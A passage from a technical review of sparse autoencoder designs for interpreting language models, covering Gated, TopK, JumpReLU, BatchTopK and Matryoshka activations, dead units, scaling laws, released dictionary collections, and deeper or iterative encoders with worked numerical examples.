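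The gate jumps from 0 to 1, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the group applied the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations. They also used these values to compute a second reconstruction, through a frozen copy of the decoder, so that the gate would learn to open for features that are present. This raises the compute for each training step by half, so they gave the ordinary ReLU autoencoders 50% more units to keep the comparison fair.

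Even so, the Gated autoencoders gave better reconstructions at any L0, on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. At many of the places tested, they needed half as many active units to reach the same loss recovered. Their $\gamma$ was close to 1.

Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. The group froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained ReLU autoencoder and learned only a new scale and shift for each unit. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated design. The L1 penalty had apparently also led training to worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

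There are two reasons for caution. ReLU codes contain many weak activations that add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction, so deleting them might close some of the gap. A gate with a sudden jump is also unlike anything in the language model itself, which again raises Bricken and colleagues' concern about encoders that are too strong. The group saw no sign of overfitting on held-out text, but did not test whether the units play a causal role in the model. Human raters who did not know which design each unit came from judged 342 units and slightly preferred the Gated ones, though the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$).

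### TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, work first released in June 2024, dropped the penalty altogether. Their encoder at OpenAI keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each hidden state and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})\big)$$

The idea comes from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. The loss consists only of the reconstruction error and a small term that revives dead units. The researcher chooses L0 directly, whereas an L1 penalty requires trying several values of $\lambda$ and measuring the resulting L0.

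JumpReLU, the design in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each unit $i$ its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts. Writing $\pi_i$ for the pre-activation,

$$z_i = \pi_i \, H(\pi_i - \theta_i)$$

where $H$ is the step function, equal to 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged. The loss adds $\lambda$ for every active unit, whatever its value, so it penalises L0 itself and causes no shrinkage.

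Suppose a code has five units with the pre-activations (2.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, −0.6), and the JumpReLU thresholds are (0.5, 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5). The three functions give:

| Function | A unit is on if its pre-activation is | Code | On/off part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | above zero | (2.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
| TopK, $k=2$ | one of the two largest | (2.1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
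| JumpReLU | above the unit's own threshold | (2.1, 0, 0.7, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

TopK keeps 0.9 and drops 0.7 because it ranks all units on one scale. In this example, JumpReLU keeps 0.7 and drops 0.9 because the second unit's threshold is at least 0.9.

TopK also activates the same number of units for every token, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the encoder keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across all the tokens. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the batch contains the token above and a second one with pre-activations (1.2, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.4). The four largest values are 2.1, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7, so the first token gets three active units and the second gets one.

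During training, a token's code depends on which other tokens are in the batch. This would be awkward in use, so after training the encoder switches to one fixed threshold for all units, estimated by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over many batches. In one trained example, the number of active units per token ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts were mostly on the marker that begins each text, which carries little information.

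All these functions have the same form, an on/off decision times a magnitude:

$$z_i = s_i \, m_i, \qquad s_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

The activation functions differ in how they set $s_i$. ReLU compares the pre-activation with zero, JumpReLU with a learned threshold, TopK with the $k$-th largest value for that token, and BatchTopK with a cutoff for the whole batch. The magnitude $m_i$ is the pre-activation, except in the Gated design, which rescales and shifts it. Gao and colleagues point out that TopK without an encoder bias amounts to JumpReLU with a threshold that adapts to each input.

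A binary code keeps $s_i$ and drops the magnitude $m_i$, so 2.1 and 0.7 in the table both become 1. Tests of written descriptions often don't use the magnitude either. For example, the precision and recall that Gao and colleagues compute for their descriptions depend only on whether a unit is on.

### Training through a step

A step function is hard to train because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is 0.9 and its threshold is 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.81 changes neither the code nor the loss, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never moves the threshold. The unit switches off when the threshold reaches 0.9, where the slope is undefined.

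A straight-through estimator gets around the step function's zero slope by replacing it with a made-up slope in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The forward pass, which computes the code and the loss, still uses the real step function. In the simplest version, the made-up slope is 1 everywhere, as if the function had passed its input straight through. Researchers had already used the method to train networks with low-precision weights, and one can read the perceptron of the 1950s as an early case.

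For JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a slope that is nonzero only close to the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}H(\pi-\theta) := -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{\pi-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(\pi) := -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{\pi-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $K$ is 1 when its argument is between −½ and ½, and 0 otherwise, so both expressions are nonzero only for inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold. The second expression has an extra factor of $\theta$ because a unit's output drops from $\theta$ to 0, rather than from 1 to 0, when it switches off at its threshold.

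These slopes are less arbitrary than they look. The loss for one input is flat in $\theta$ except at a jump, but the average loss over many inputs is smooth, because raising the threshold a little switches the unit off for a few of them. The true slope of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i=\theta_i]-\lambda\big)\,\rho_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

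where $\rho_i(\theta_i)$ measures how densely the pre-activations lie around the threshold. $I_i$ is the squared error that switching the unit off would add, averaged over inputs just above and just below the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the penalty it would save. The group proved that the made-up slopes give a standard statistical estimate of this quantity.

For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs fall in a window of width $\varepsilon = 0.1$ around the threshold. The estimated density is $20/(1000 \times 0.1) = 0.2$. If switching the unit off adds 0.3 to the error on average, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the slope is $(0.3-0.5)\times 0.2 = -0.04$. The average loss falls as the threshold rises, so gradient descent raises the threshold. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the slope would be $+0.04$, and gradient descent would lower the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is narrow, because few inputs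 fall inside it, and biased if the window is wide. The group chose a width of 0.001 for hidden states scaled to a standard size.

A JumpReLU autoencoder needs substitute gradients only for its thresholds. The value of an active unit varies with its pre-activation, so the encoder's weights get an ordinary gradient from the reconstruction error. A binary unit is always 0 or 1, so its encoder can learn from the reconstruction error only through a substitute gradient. The two binary designs take this gradient from a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve.

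### How the functions compare

Each group found its own design best, or tied for best, in most of its comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed GPT-2's hidden states better than ReLU and about as well as Gated. When they put the reconstructions back into the model, TopK did better than both. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders with 131,000 units on 8 billion tokens each, using hidden states from Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU beat Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better than TopK in every comparison, and better than JumpReLU on GPT-2. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the hidden states better than JumpReLU, but it raised the next-token loss by less than JumpReLU did only when L0 was 16, the lowest value they tried.

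The practical differences may matter as much. TopK and BatchTopK let the researcher fix L0 in advance, while basic JumpReLU requires a search over $\lambda$. JumpReLU takes less compute to run because it treats each unit independently and so does not have to sort the pre-activations.

Better reconstruction did not make the units easier to understand. Five people rated 405 units from the Gemma 2 9B autoencoders without knowing which design each came from, and gave the three designs similar ratings. Google's Gemini Flash wrote the descriptions and made the predictions for simulation scoring. These scores also varied much less between designs than within each design. In 2025 and 2026, researchers separately tested which functions recover features that are known in advance.

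TopK and JumpReLU also produce more dense units than the Gated design, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Fewer than 80 of the 131,000 units (0.06%) were active on more than 10% of tokens. They make up a larger share of the code than of the dictionary, since 70 such units would account for at least seven active units on an average token. Some dense units are easy to interpret. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues always found the same two densest units, one increasingly active towards the end of the text and the other towards the beginning.

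### Matryoshka dictionaries

As dictionaries grow, a general unit can split into narrower ones. It can also stop responding to some of the cases it should cover, a fault researchers call feature absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of several sizes on a small model that writes children's stories. In the autoencoder with 300 units, one unit was active on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In the autoencoder with 1,000 units, the matching unit no longer responded to "Lily", because a new unit for that one name responded instead.

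Limiting the number of active units favors dictionaries that fold a general feature into a more specific one. For example, if "female" has the direction (1, 0) and "Lily in particular" has the direction (0, 1), the token "Lily" is (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions needs two active units for "Lily". If the second vector points along (1, 1) instead, one unit is enough and the reconstruction is still perfect. The code is sparser, but the first unit is no longer active for "Lily", so anyone who relies on it to detect female words will miss that token.

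Matryoshka autoencoders, which take their name from the Russian nesting dolls, change the loss rather than the activation function. The units have a fixed order, and the first $m$ of them have to reconstruct the hidden state without help from the rest, for several values of $m$ at once:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

(A small term for dead units is again left out.) If the smallest dictionary in the example contains only the "female" unit, its squared error on the token "Lily" is 1 with the unit on and 2 with it off, so training keeps the unit on. The best vector for the second unit is then (0, 1), which adds only what the first unit leaves out.

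For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 units, with BatchTopK as the activation function. They measured absorption on the simple task of recognising a word's first letter. At an L0 of 40, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a plain BatchTopK autoencoder. It also used a single unit for each letter, while the plain one used three on average. The two had similar interpretability scores, but the nested autoencoder explained slightly less variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

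*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Millions of units and the problem of dead ones

In May 2024, Anthropic showed that the method works on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They kept ReLU and the L1 penalty, but multiplied each value in the penalty by the length of its dictionary vector. Lengthening the vectors then no longer lowered the penalty, so the group no longer had to fix their lengths.

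On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many units were far more abstract than those from the one-layer model of 2023. A unit for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Other units responded both to code with security vulnerabilities and to general discussion of them.

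Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recount in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but the dictionary had units for only about 60% of them. They take this as a reason to train on one subject at a time instead of building ever-larger general dictionaries. Their own autoencoders, trained on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, explained up to 20% more variance than general ones of the same size for the same Gemma 2 models, but this approach requires a separate dictionary for every subject.

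Larger dictionaries also had a higher share of dead units, meaning units that were not active once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the three Claude dictionaries, from smallest to largest, 2%, 35% and 65% of units were dead. The largest therefore had about 12 million live units and the middle one 2.7 million, so eight times the width gave just over four times as many live units. By this definition, a unit that correctly detects something occurring once in a billion tokens would usually count as dead too.

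Units die because a unit that is off contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the error and its encoder row does not change. If initialization or an early update leaves a unit's pre-activation too low on every input, nothing in the basic loss will raise it again. Under TopK, the unit's pre-activation must also be among the k largest, and a wider dictionary has more units competing for those k places. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units died without countermeasures.

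Bricken and colleagues had reset dead units at fixed points in training. Gao and colleagues relied on two other remedies. The first is to start each encoder row pointing in the same direction as its decoder vector, so that a unit responds from the beginning to the inputs it can help to rebuild. (The two are free to drift apart afterwards.) The other is an extra loss term called AuxK. It takes the error that the active units leave behind, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and has the best-matching dead units, typically 512 of them, try to reconstruct it:

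$$L_{aux} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

The term has a weight of about 1/32 in the total loss and adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. It gives dead units a gradient again, which trains them to represent what the dictionary is still missing. With both remedies, only 7% of units were dead in the group's largest autoencoder, which has 16 million units and was trained on GPT-4's hidden states for 40 billion tokens.

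That autoencoder also shows that some scores can be misleadingly high. It recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the hidden state to zero, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues add that many of the autoencoder's units were not yet adequately monosemantic when viewed on random examples.

### Scaling laws

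Both companies used scaling laws, formulas fitted to small runs that predict the results of larger ones, to choose their training runs. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss falls roughly as a power of the compute used, and that the best number of units grows somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps. They used the loss as a stand-in for quality because they had no direct measure, and say they have little confidence that it is the best stand-in.

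Gao and colleagues fitted the share of variance left unexplained on GPT-4 as

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own training. A hundred times more compute reduces the second term by about a third and never touches the 0.09. Some of that remainder may be noise without any structure, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture.

Another of their formulas relates the error of fully trained autoencoders to the number of units $n$ and the number of active ones $k$. With $k = 32$, it gives an error of about 0.51 for 16,000 units and 0.42 for 131,000. Raising $k$ to 128 with 16,000 units gives 0.43, so using four times as many active units reduces the error about as much as using eight times as many units in total. The number of tokens needed for full training grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so an autoencoder with eight times as many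 units needs about four times as many tokens. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

Wider dictionaries have lower error, but they also restrict the code less, because choosing 32 units out of 131,000 conveys more information than choosing 32 out of 16,000. On GPT-2, wider dictionaries also generally improved the other measures, including how well the best single unit detects a labelled property. Raising $k$ gave mixed results. At $k = 512$, close to the 768 dimensions of the hidden state, many units became dense and the trends no longer held.

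### Public collections in 2025 and 2026

Few academic groups can afford to train dictionaries for every layer of a model, so much research relies on dictionaries that companies and larger groups release. The first large collection in 2024 was Google's Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope followed for Llama 3.1 8B.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) combined JumpReLU with Matryoshka training in *Gemma Scope 2*. They replaced the plain penalty on L0 with one that grows with the square of L0's distance from a chosen target, which removes the search over $\lambda$. They also penalized dense units, those that are active too often, to reduce their number. Google DeepMind (2025) released the collection in December, partly as a tool for auditing and debugging AI agents.

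Alibaba's Qwen Team used TopK for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), with the AuxK term at its usual weight of 1/32, and almost all of the dictionaries ended with a negligible number of dead units. The collection includes dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another set of dictionaries for Qwen3, this time for the instruction-tuned models.

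| Collection | Language models | Design | Units per dictionary | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | JumpReLU, nested | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion | JumpReLU | 16,000 or 65,000 (1.7 billion model) | 80 or 160 |

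None of the three uses the L1 penalty, and their dictionaries are far smaller than the largest ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which have 34 million and 16 million units respectively. He and colleagues call full coverage of a large model highly resource-intensive, and they have so far covered only the first nine layers of the residual stream in their 8-billion-parameter model.

Reconstruction figures from different collections are hard to compare because a few hidden states, often those for the first token of a text, are far longer than the rest. Suppose 99 ordinary hidden states each lie at a squared distance of 1 from the mean, and one very long one lies at 901. An autoencoder that reconstructs the long one perfectly but leaves half of the variance in the others unexplained has a total squared error of 49.5 out of 1,000. It explains 95% of the variance overall, but only 50% for ordinary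 tokens.

The Qwen Team filtered out the longest hidden states during training but did not specify the cutoff. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore reports the total error and a separate content error for each of 44 released autoencoders, which come from both Gemma Scope collections, Llama Scope and OpenAI.

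## Deeper encoders and nonlinear decoders, 2024 to 2026

The dictionaries in these collections all get their codes from one linear map followed by one nonlinear function, instead of searching for a code for each input as sparse coding does. Researchers call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best sparse code for the same dictionary.

### A proof that one pass falls short

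O'Neill and colleagues proved that the gap cannot be zero under three conditions. Up to $K$ of the $N$ features can be present at once, with $K$ at least 2. The hidden state has $M$ dimensions, where $K\log(N/K) \le M < N$. The feature directions have the restricted isometry property, which roughly means that two different sparse codes never give nearly the same hidden state. Compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) then guarantees that a search can find the true code, but a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot find it for every input.

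The three directions 120 degrees apart show why. Suppose that strengths are never negative and at most two features are present. Every point in the plane then has exactly one code, so the problem has a solution. Unit 1 should return $a$ whenever the first feature has strength $a$. If its encoder row is $w$ and the input is $af_1 + bf_2$, this requires

$$a\,(w\cdot f_1) + b\,(w\cdot f_2) = a$$

for every positive $a$ and $b$. The right side does not depend on $b$, so $w\cdot f_2$ must be zero. The input $af_1 + bf_3$ forces $w\cdot f_3$ to be zero in the same way. But $f_2$ and $f_3$ span the plane, and the only vector perpendicular to both is zero. A unit with that row ignores its input. Adding a bias changes nothing, because a constant cannot cancel a term that varies with $b$.

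The general proof uses the same idea. For $N$ inputs with one feature each, the pre-activations of all $N$ units form an $N \times N$ table. Because the encoder must also handle pairs of features, every off-diagonal entry must be exactly zero, which gives the table rank $N$. But each entry is a linear function of only $M$ numbers, so the rank cannot exceed $M$.

This worst-case result concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code and does not establish how large the gap is on typical inputs. Earlier proofs had shown that a one-pass encoder can recover most randomly drawn codes if its weights start close enough to the true dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible.

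A binary code makes the encoder's task easier, because each unit only has to be on or off. If every feature in the example is either absent or at strength 1, the reading along $f_1$ is at least 0.5 when the first feature is present and at most 0 when it is absent, so a threshold of 0.25 is always right. No threshold is always right if strengths can vary. The input $0.2f_1 + f_2$ has a reading of −0.3, and $0.5f_2$, which does not contain the first feature, has a reading of −0.25, so any threshold low enough to accept the first input also accepts the second.

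In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) considered hidden states made of on/off features plus random noise. They proved that if a feature's vector overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single linear reading gives the exact probability that the feature is present. Their example is a wet lawn, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof isn't direct evidence about the sprinkler, but it makes rain more likely, and rain would account for the wet lawn. Statisticians call this explaining away. A fixed weighted sum can't express it, because how much the lawn counts as evidence for the sprinkler depends on the roof.

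The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU, Gated autoencoders with shared weights, and BatchTopK with its fixed threshold. It does not cover TopK, because whether a TopK unit is on depends on all the other pre-activations. The value of an active TopK unit is still one linear reading, so with $k = 2$, TopK picks the right two units in the three-vector example but cannot give them the right strengths on every input.

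### Encoders with a hidden layer

The obvious fix is a deeper encoder. O'Neill and colleagues replaced the encoder's linear map with an MLP, which has a hidden layer and a second nonlinearity, and kept the linear decoder. They first tested it on 8-dimensional artificial data with 16 features, 3 of them present at a time. To score it, they matched each true feature with one unit and averaged the correlations within each pair, so a perfect score is 1.

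When the encoders were trained to imitate the true codes, an MLP with 1,024 hidden neurons scored about 0.1 higher than the usual encoder. When only the true dictionary was supplied, MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the usual encoder, and inference-time optimisation scored highest. This method keeps a dictionary fixed and searches for the code of each new input, here starting from the encoder's output.

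When neither the codes nor the dictionary were known in advance, as is the case with a language model, sparse coding with a full search found codes that scored over 10% higher than those of the other methods. MLP encoders had only a slight advantage over the usual ones, and inference-time optimisation on the learned dictionary scored about the same as the encoder it was meant to improve. In a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and known codes, the MLPs' advantage grew slightly. The features in these tests were independent of each other, which is unlikely to be true of language.

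The group then trained three autoencoders with 16,896 units each on 406 million tokens, using GPT-2's residual stream at layer 9. GPT-4o described 500 random units from each and tested the descriptions on new text.

| Encoder | Relative squared error | L0 | Dead units | Median F1 of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map and ReLU | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
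| Search with 100 steps | 0.070 | about 19 | 0% | about 0.6 |

(The search leaves many tiny values that are not exactly zero, so its L0 counts only values above 0.00001.)

The MLP encoder had lower error with fewer active units, and its units were much easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues take this as evidence against the belief that only simple encoders give readable units. They also say that the MLP's lead over the usual encoder still needs an explanation and that they had not tuned the search well. The comparison covers one layer of a small model and does not include TopK or JumpReLU. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from the ten tokens that activated each unit most strongly, so the scores may not reflect weaker activations.

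### Encoders that correct themselves

A different kind of encoder computes a first code, checks what it has failed to reconstruct and adjusts. The classic method is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. For codes without negative values, one step is

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z + \eta\, W_{dec}^{\top}(x - W_{dec}\,z) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

The term in brackets, $x - W_{dec}\,z$, is the residual, the part of the input that the current code does not reconstruct. The algorithm takes the dot product of the residual with each dictionary vector, adds a fraction $\eta$ of the result to the matching unit, subtracts a small constant and sets negative values to zero. If the code starts at zero, the first step is an ordinary ReLU encoder that shares its weights with the decoder and has a negative bias.

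For the input $2f_1 + f_2$, with the three vectors from before, $\eta = 1$ and no penalty, the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the first code is (1.5, 0, 0). It misses the second feature because the first feature cancels its reading. The residual is $0.5f_1 + f_2$, with readings of 0, 0.75 and −0.75, so the second code is (1.5, 0.75, 0). Two more steps give (1.875, 0.75, 0) and (1.875, 0.94, 0), and the codes approach the correct answer, (2, 1, 0).

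ISTA can need many steps. FISTA is a faster version. LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun proposed in 2010, fixes the number of steps and learns the matrices used in each one. LISTA is therefore also an amortised encoder, but its layers correspond to steps of the search.

Matching pursuit, from 1993, adds one unit at a time. It picks the dictionary vector with the largest reading, gives that unit the reading as its value, subtracts the unit's contribution and repeats on the residual. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built this into an autoencoder, MP-SAE, which needs no separate encoder matrix because it takes its readings with the dictionary vectors.

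With the overlapping vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) from earlier, a one-pass encoder with tied weights switches on both units even when only one feature is present. If the input is (0.8, 0.6), its dot products with the two vectors are 0.8 and 1. Matching pursuit picks the second vector and subtracts it, which leaves a remainder of zero, so the first unit stays off.

Matching pursuit can still get strengths wrong. An input with the first feature at 2 and the second at 1 is (2.8, 0.6), with readings of 2.8 and 2.6. It gives the first unit 2.8, which includes the part of the second feature that lies in the same direction. The residual is (0, 0.6), so the second unit gets only 0.36. The first unit's reading is now negative, but the algorithm always picks the largest reading, so it never goes back to reduce that unit, whereas ISTA would.

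Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders work only when the dictionary vectors are nearly perpendicular, which discourages autoencoders from learning overlapping features. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, MP-SAE reconstructed better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK at every sparsity they tried. With ten active units, its reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its dictionary vectors overlapped more overall, but the ones it chose for any one image overlapped less. The first vectors chosen tended to look like whole digits and the later ones like pen strokes.

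The group's main paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), connects this to hierarchies, such as animal, dog and poodle. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the vector just chosen, so the next vector must describe something the last one could not. The residual is a nonlinear function of the input, since it depends on which vectors were chosen earlier. Matching pursuit can therefore detect features that no single direction in the hidden state would. The group found such features in models that process images and text together. On artificial trees of features, MP-SAE preserved the structure better than other autoencoders.

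### When better codes do not give better features

MP-SAE did worse on a language model. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained versions with 32,000 units on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders at equal L0. MP-SAE explained the most variance but scored clearly lower on sparse probing, with either one unit or 16. It also had much more feature absorption, although less would be expected from the hierarchical argument. The versions in which the number of steps varied by input took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two for an ordinary autoencoder, because each step takes as much computation as a full pass through a normal encoder.

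Chanin, who calls the comparison informal, suggests that the good reconstruction and the poor probing have the same cause. Absorption reduces the number of active units needed, so an encoder that is better at minimising error may also be better at using absorption.

SAE training time is easier to reduce than feature absorption. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* builds its dictionary from recorded hidden states, adding a state whenever matching pursuit with the existing entries reconstructs it with too large an error. Building the dictionary takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, so the method could be applied to Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters using relatively little compute.

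If a better search does not find better features, the problem may be the dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to separate the effects of the search and the dictionary. They trained on some combinations of features and tested on others. For example, the first feature might always appear with the second in training and with the third in the test. An encoder that has learned to treat the second feature as a sign of the first will fail on the test.

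With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly, and a classifier on its codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. The group then kept the SAEs' learned dictionaries but replaced their encoders with FISTA. This barely helped, whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's own code, because many dictionary vectors pointed in the wrong directions. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that inference-time optimisation helped with the true dictionary but not with a learned one.

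Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried using FISTA while learning the dictionary. In a test with 100 features, 10 present at once, 1,000 training examples were enough to raise the correlation with the true features from about 0.5 to 0.98. SAEs did not catch up even with more data. But the advantage disappeared as the problem grew. At 5,000 features, which is still fewer than a dictionary for a language model needs, the vectors learned with FISTA had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and the codes were about as poor as those of SAEs.

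Classifiers on the FISTA codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 units, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The improvement was consistent across datasets but small, and none of the datasets tested new combinations of features.

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the shared encoder for several faults, including absorption and dead units. Vafaii and colleagues' summary of the experiments reports mixed results for the remedies. Extra ISTA steps improved reconstruction on a BatchTopK dictionary but hardly changed its probing scores. Replacing the encoder with ISTA worsened feature splitting for a TopK autoencoder on Gemma and left more dead units in a ReLU autoencoder on Pythia. On Pythia-160M, however, iterative inference made units more selective and usually improved the results of intervening on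 them. Sun and colleagues' proposal, a set of encoders that each handle a group of inputs, removed dead units on Gemma but scored lower than a standard SAE on the same probes.

Vafaii and colleagues tried to improve inference and dictionary learning together. Their design, BeFOND, has no encoder and treats each feature as either on or off. The code holds the probability that each feature is on. The algorithm performs explaining away, in which a feature gains support at each step if its vector matches the input and loses support if other probably active features with overlapping vectors already account for the match.

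The other half of the design changes how fast the dictionary learns rare features relative to common ones. With plain gradient descent, a feature present in one of every 10,000 tokens gets, on average, an update one hundredth the size of that for a feature present in one of every 100. BeFOND's learning rule divides out this difference, exactly under idealised conditions and approximately in practice.

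BeFOND, trained on Gemma 2 2B with about 524,000 units and only 50 million tokens, had a single-unit probing accuracy of 0.789, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka autoencoder. It also scored 0.827 on RAVEL, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of something without changing the others. BeFOND matched the probing accuracy of Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoder after about 6 million training tokens, compared with the 8 billion used for that autoencoder. The differences in probing accuracy were smaller with five units.

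The most informative baseline also infers its codes iteratively but trains its dictionary with Adam, the standard optimiser. It scored 0.751 on probing and 0.685 on RAVEL, worse than the one-pass autoencoders. Iterative inference alone therefore does not explain BeFOND's results, and the new learning rule probably matters a great deal.

### Can an encoder be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues had preferred an encoder similar to an MLP layer, because a stronger one might extract features that the language model cannot. If an encoder needs 20 steps of subtraction to detect a feature, the model's next layer may be unable to detect it. The unit could then be an accurate description of the text but no evidence of what the model does with it.

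O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive because a hidden state is the product of many rounds of attention and MLP layers, so there is no reason to expect a single linear map to decode it. Later layers could also decode it over several steps. A deeper encoder keeps the linear decoder, so each unit still contributes a fixed direction that researchers can use to steer the model.

A strong encoder could compute an easily described property that the model never uses, so the F1 scores of MLP encoders do not show whether the model uses what they compute. RAVEL and the interventions on Pythia provide better evidence, because they test whether changing a unit changes the output as intended. Iterative inference usually helped on Pythia, but on RAVEL the iterative baseline trained with Adam did worse than one-pass autoencoders, although BeFOND did well. A successful intervention still does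 not show that later layers normally respond to the quantity the encoder computed.

A deeper encoder can also overfit. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working largely alone, adapted LISTA into an autoencoder and tested it on artificial data with about 16,000 known features. Together with several other changes, this raised the F1 score for detecting those features from 0.88 to 0.97. With more than three steps, however, the autoencoder explained more variance but matched the known features less well. No list of true features exists for a real model, so a researcher who looked only at explained variance there would mistake the overfitted version for the better one. When tested on real language models, the LISTA encoder broke at the original step size and gave no clear gain at smaller ones.

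### Decoders that multiply units

A stronger encoder does not change the assumption that features simply add up. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *PolySAE* with the example of "Starbucks". The name means more than "star" plus "coffee", so if a dictionary has only those two units, their sum cannot distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. An ordinary SAE can add a third unit for Starbucks, which works well for reconstruction but does not show how the concept relates to its parts.

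PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds products of units to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2\sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

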